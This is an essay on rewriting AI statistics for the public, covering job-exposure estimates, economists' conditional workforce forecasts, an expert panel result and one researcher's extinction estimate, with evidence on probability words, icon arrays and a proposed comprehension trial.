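The choice of comparisons creates the same problem for readers who are given a number. If a newspaper reports a 1% chance of extinction from AI, the figure looks small next to a coin toss or the roll of a die, but enormous next to the chance of being killed by lightning or a newborn's chance of becoming president. Including examples both above and below the figure would be fairer, but they would still convey only the probability, since a lightning strike usually kills one person and extinction would kill everyone. When the number comes from a survey that supplied its own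 examples, readers also need to see those examples, because an answer of "1 in 15 million" may partly reflect which ones the researchers chose.

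## Rewriting AI figures for the public

A writer can prevent many misreadings of an AI figure by stating what kind of number it is, what event it describes, and what reference class, time horizon and condition apply. It also helps to rule out one conclusion that readers are likely to jump to.

### An exposure estimate

> Before: 80% of US workers will have jobs impacted by AI.

> After: In 2023, researchers judged which work tasks would take half the time or less with a language model and, in some cases, extra software. About 80 of every 100 US workers were in occupations where at least 10% of the tasks met that standard. The researchers set no date and did not estimate how many people will lose their jobs.

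The first version is close to VICE's headline. The rewrite replaces "will" with a judgment about what is possible, because the researchers assessed language models, not employers' plans. It replaces "impacted" with a definite event, halving the time a task takes. It also restores the 10% of tasks, names the reference class (US workers, grouped by occupation) and mentions the software that the estimate assumes people have. It still simplifies the estimate, in which tasks needing extra software counted only half towards the 10%.

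Defining the event matters because "exposure" has no standard meaning. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares six published measures with its own. The average occupation scores 8% on a measure of what Claude already does, 24% on the paper's own measure, and 32% on a rating of what a language model could fully automate. All three are percentages of an occupation's work, and a journalist could call any of them "AI exposure".

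In a column for IZA World of Labor, Yin recommends publishing a range across methods instead of a single number. That is good advice, but a writer can't use the 14% to 51% from Yin's study as the range for the 80% figure, because the range is for the average share of tasks and the 80% is a share of workers.

### A conditional job forecast

> Before: A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force, economists warn.

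> After: On average, economists surveyed in late 2025 and early 2026 gave a 14% chance that AI in 2030 will be best described by a scenario in which it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, the typical economist expects 55 of every 100 US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 59 if progress is slow. The gap is roughly 10 million people, but it is not a forecast of layoffs.

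The rewrite restores the scenario and the date that HCAMag's headline left out. It gives the scenario's probability first, so readers know the economists thought the scenario unlikely before they see the 10 million. It uses "best description" because Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the closest overall match.

"Push out" suggests that AI removes people from jobs they already have. The 10 million comes from comparing two forecasts, so the rewrite presents that comparison. Karger and colleagues caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too, so even "10 million because of AI" would be too strong.

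A longer article should add the typical economist's range for the rapid scenario, from 45.5% to 61%. The economists' pooled forecasts also gave roughly a 14% chance that participation falls below 45% *if* progress is rapid. Writers should present this result carefully, because readers who see it beside the 14% chance *of* rapid progress could easily confuse the two.

### A panel result

> Before: The average expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

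> After: In summer 2025, 339 experts predicted how their panel would vote at the end of 2030 on whether AI progress had been closest to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. Taking every possibility into account, they expected, on average, 23 of every 100 panel members to choose "rapid", but they weren't asked how likely rapid progress is.

Here the event changes from progress in AI to a vote about it, and the reference class becomes the members of the panel. "Taking every possibility into account" means that the prediction isn't conditional on anything, and "predicted" and "on average" show that the number is an average of forecasts.

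The last sentence is there because the institute first reported this share of votes as a chance.

### One researcher's extinction estimate

> Before: There's a 10% chance of AI killing all humans.

> After: Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, personally believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. He did not say how much more. This is his judgment about a single event, and there is no record of similar cases to base it on. He stated no conditions, but he considers the risk from today's models low and is worried about more advanced ones.

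The rewrite restores who holds the belief, the date and the words "more than". Fortune (2026) kept all three by quoting the post, with the symbol spelled out as "greater than 10 percent". The rewrite also replaces the ambiguous "could" used in many reports with "will".

ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) relays the remark about today's models from the BBC's reporting. Without the remark, a reader might think the danger comes from the chatbot on her phone. An editor with more space could add a reason for the estimate. In the same post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

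### Words, numbers or both

An editor who finds these numbers cumbersome might prefer "unlikely" or "likely". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested what is lost when words replace numbers. They gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that half of the civilians were "likely" to survive, some read that the chance of this was "60% - 90%", and some read both the word and the range. Other participants read "unlikely", 10% to 40%, or both. For half of the sample, the report was about civilians dying instead of surviving.

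The words and ranges came from a NATO scheme. Participants saw the scheme beforehand, but half of those given only words saw it without its numbers. Everyone then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

| Format | Best estimate within the intended range | Best estimate within a point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 40% | 37% |
| Numbers | 69% | 6% |
| Words and numbers | 69% | 9% |

The middle column covers the 902 people who had seen the scheme with its numbers. Among people who read only words, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Mandel and Irwin suggest that many of these people meant "don't know". The scenario may also have contributed, because the sentence was about *half* of the civilians, and some participants may have given the share who would survive instead of the chance, which would be the same mistake as in the panel result.

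Numbers did better partly because the range stayed on the screen while people answered. More surprisingly, 31% of the people who could see a range still gave a best estimate outside it.

Earlier experiments with sentences from climate reports, including one with samples from 24 countries, found that putting a number beside a probability word helps readers. None of them had a group that saw only numbers, so they could not show whether the word helped too. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, adding the word to the number did not help.

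Words can also make a small risk look large. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (Riera, Latorraca and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that constipation was a "common" side effect estimated its probability at 34% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, estimated 8%.

If a newspaper replaced the economists' 14% with "unlikely", some readers might imagine something close to even odds. Printing "unlikely (10% to 40%)" would prevent that, but Mandel and Irwin point out that readers may take the range for the experts' uncertainty about the event, when it only defines the word. For AI forecasts, it seems better to leave the word out.

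### What each format can fix

| Format | Misreading it addresses | Evidence from weather or medicine | Tested on AI figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reference class | "30% of the day" or "30% of my own encounters" | Limited; in weather it helped only when the forecast also named the area | Apparently not |
| Counts out of 100 | Losing track of the whole group | Strong for arithmetic, insufficient for a single chance | Apparently not |
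| Both outcomes stated | Taking a possible event for a certain one | Limited; one weather experiment in favour, mixed results in medicine | Apparently not |
| Icon array | Forgetting the people who are unaffected | Good compared with pictures of only the affected; mixed compared with bar graphs | Apparently not |
| Range | Treating an estimate as exact | Moderate that it costs little trust; weak on understanding | Apparently not |
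| Comparison risk | Grossly overestimating a rare risk | Moderate, but the examples can pull answers towards them | Partly; one extinction survey changed the examples and answer format together |
| Words with numbers | Reading "likely" and "unlikely" alike | Good compared with words alone; no gain over numbers alone, in an intelligence scenario | Apparently not |

The strength ratings are rough because the studies measured different things. Riera and colleagues, relying mainly on the 2011 Cochrane review, list counts among the formats that seem to help, but the 2025 reviews found no clear advantage in using counts to present a single chance. The rewrites therefore use counts for shares of people and percentages for the chance of an event.

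The last column may soon change. In a reply to Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Connacher Murphy of the institute wrote that it was including framing tests in its expert panel. But those tests concern how experts answer, not how the public reads the results.

### People, futures and pictures

An icon array of 100 people works well for showing a share of jobs. If AI eliminates 10 of every 100 jobs, 10 coloured figures correctly show what happens to the group. The array also works for the panel result, because the 23 coloured figures represent people casting votes. The exposure estimate is harder to draw, because 80 coloured figures look like 80 people out of work. A designer could instead colour a tenth of each of those 80 figures and add a note that the share is larger for many workers.

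The same picture would badly misrepresent a 10% chance of extinction, because it suggests that 10 people die and 90 survive. A hundred small globes would be better, each standing for a possible future, with nobody left alive on 10 of them. This preserves the all-or-nothing outcome, but it also implies that somebody examined 100 futures and counted the disasters. Weather forecasters do something like that when they run many simulations of tomorrow, but Hubinger was stating a belief, so the caption would have to explain that the globes only illustrate it. The designer would also have to decide how to show "more than 10%", perhaps by letting the colour fade out over the next few globes.

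The conditional forecast needs both pictures. The first would show 100 futures, 14 of them with rapid progress. The second would show 100 adults in one of those 14 futures, 55 of them in the labour force. Showing only the second would leave out the condition that progress is rapid, as the headline did.

Axios compared a 10% risk of extinction with the same risk from a plane. Apart from any anchoring effect, such a comparison pushes readers toward a particular judgment of the extinction risk.

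### Occupational and national figures

Most workers would rather see a number for their own occupation than one for the whole country, which is less relevant to them but not necessarily less reliable. Steele and Cruz built their measure to help people choose careers, using records of what people ask Claude and ChatGPT. About 85% of the tasks in the Claude data had no recorded queries, so they assumed that AI could take over 5% of each. They assumed 80% for most of the tasks with the heaviest use. These are reasonable guesses, but a student who looks up her future occupation may not realise how much of its score comes from them.

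A national figure is more reliable than the occupation scores behind it only if the errors in those scores cancel out. Suppose a rater scores half of all occupations 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low. The national average is right, even though every occupation's score is wrong. If another rater scores every occupation 10 points too high, the national average is also 10 points too high, but the occupations are still ranked correctly.

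AI raters seem to make the second kind of error on a large scale. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models rate 44 kinds of task in each of 25 broad occupational groups. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The rankings were much more consistent, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92. A worker could therefore trust her occupation's rank more than the national share.

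This conflicts with the weak correlations that Northwestern University reported from Yin's study, perhaps because Henseke and colleagues used broad occupational groups. Until someone explains the difference, a careful writer would tell a worker how her occupation ranks under several models, for example "in the most exposed fifth according to seven of nine models". Averaging the models raised the reliability of the rankings from 0.75 to 0.96 in the British study, but it can't remove a mistake that all nine share. The think tank Equitable Growth notes that nobody can yet check the scores against what happens to jobs.

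### Will readers put up with the qualifications?

The full rewrites are several times as long as the statements they replace, and some readers will stop before the end. More information doesn't always help those who keep reading, either. In a trial that Riera and colleagues describe, 407 people compared two treatments. Of those shown the benefit as a relative reduction in risk, 60% understood which treatment was better, compared with 43% of those shown it in three formats at once.

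That is a reason to choose one format and put the most important qualification first. Headlines have room for it. ZMINA's headline already includes "over 10%" and makes clear whose estimate it is, and adding "by 2036" would take two words. HCAMag's could have been "If AI advances rapidly, the US workforce could be 10 million smaller by 2050", which is one word longer than the original. This version still lacks the 14%, which could go in the article's opening sentence. For the exposure estimate, "AI could speed up some tasks for 80% of US workers" is no longer than VICE's version. It is unknown how many readers even these short qualifications would lose.

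### Can clearer numbers still alarm or reassure?

A campaigner could accurately quote the 10 million figure, and a technology company could accurately quote the 86% chance that rapid progress won't happen. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch, although he had stated his estimate fairly clearly.

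Vague statements don't protect against alarm or misuse, since "AI could kill everyone" is at least as alarming as "more than 10% by 2036", and "experts disagree" is easier to use as reassurance than a range. Full statements also make distortions easier to catch, because a reader who has seen "September 2036" will notice when somebody changes it to 2030. Whether a statement describes deaths or survivors can still affect how people feel about a risk, but it made no significant difference to the probabilities that Mandel and Irwin's participants reported.

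### A trial of formats

Researchers could test much of this with one experiment on employed adults. They would randomly assign each person to one of five groups:

1. The short "before" version of the exposure estimate.
2. The full rewrite, with "80%".
3. The full rewrite, with "80 of every 100".
4. The same text as group 3, with an icon array.
5. A text that has nothing to do with AI.

Each of the first four groups differs from the next in only one way, so the researchers could tell whether the explanation, the count or the picture made the difference. They could also record how many people read to the end.

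Before and after reading, everyone would estimate their chance of losing their main job within 12 months *for any reason*, because a question about losing it to AI would be much harder to score. The first four groups would then choose what the 80 refers to: workers who will lose their jobs, workers whose occupations include tasks that AI could speed up, experts who expect job losses, or the respondent's own chance of losing their job. This question should come last, since its answer options could teach people what the figure means.

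A year later, the researchers would find out who had lost a job and calculate each person's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

(forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if she lost her job and 0 if she kept it. Lower scores are better.

Take a bookkeeper who gives herself a 10% chance of losing her job, reads the short version, and raises her forecast to 40%. If she keeps her job, her score is 0.10² = 0.01 for the first forecast and 0.40² = 0.16 for the second, so reading the statement made her forecast worse. If she loses it, the scores are 0.90² = 0.81 and 0.60² = 0.36, and the second forecast was better. One result can't show which forecast was more reasonable. But if her true chance was 10%, her expected score rises from 0.09 to 0.18:

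0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.18

For the comprehension question, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Brier scores are much noisier. If 13% of participants lost their jobs, and everyone in one group had forecast 20% and everyone in another 15%, the average scores would be 0.118 and 0.1135. Detecting that difference would take about 37,000 people in each group.

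Asking for a forecast both before and after reading solves most of this problem. Much of the noise comes from who happens to lose a job, and that is the same for both of a person's forecasts. If a format moved everyone from 20% to 15%, about 440 people would be enough to detect the improvement. A real trial would need more, because people would change their answers by different amounts and the comparison group's answers would shift too. One drawback is that people who have just given an answer tend to repeat it.

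The researchers should keep the results for comprehension and forecasting separate. A format could improve comprehension without improving anyone's forecast, because knowing what the figure of 80 refers to tells a worker little about her own employer. They could also apply the consistency test to each group's forecasts. A recession during the year would favour whichever format had worried people most, so the researchers would have to repeat the trial before trusting the Brier scores. People who lose their jobs may be harder to reach, so the researchers should ask for access to employment records at the start, as was done in the German survey of occupational mobility.

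For the extinction estimate, only the comprehension part is possible. Researchers could show half of the participants a picture of 100 people and the other half a picture of 100 globes, then ask both groups how many people would be alive if the event happened.
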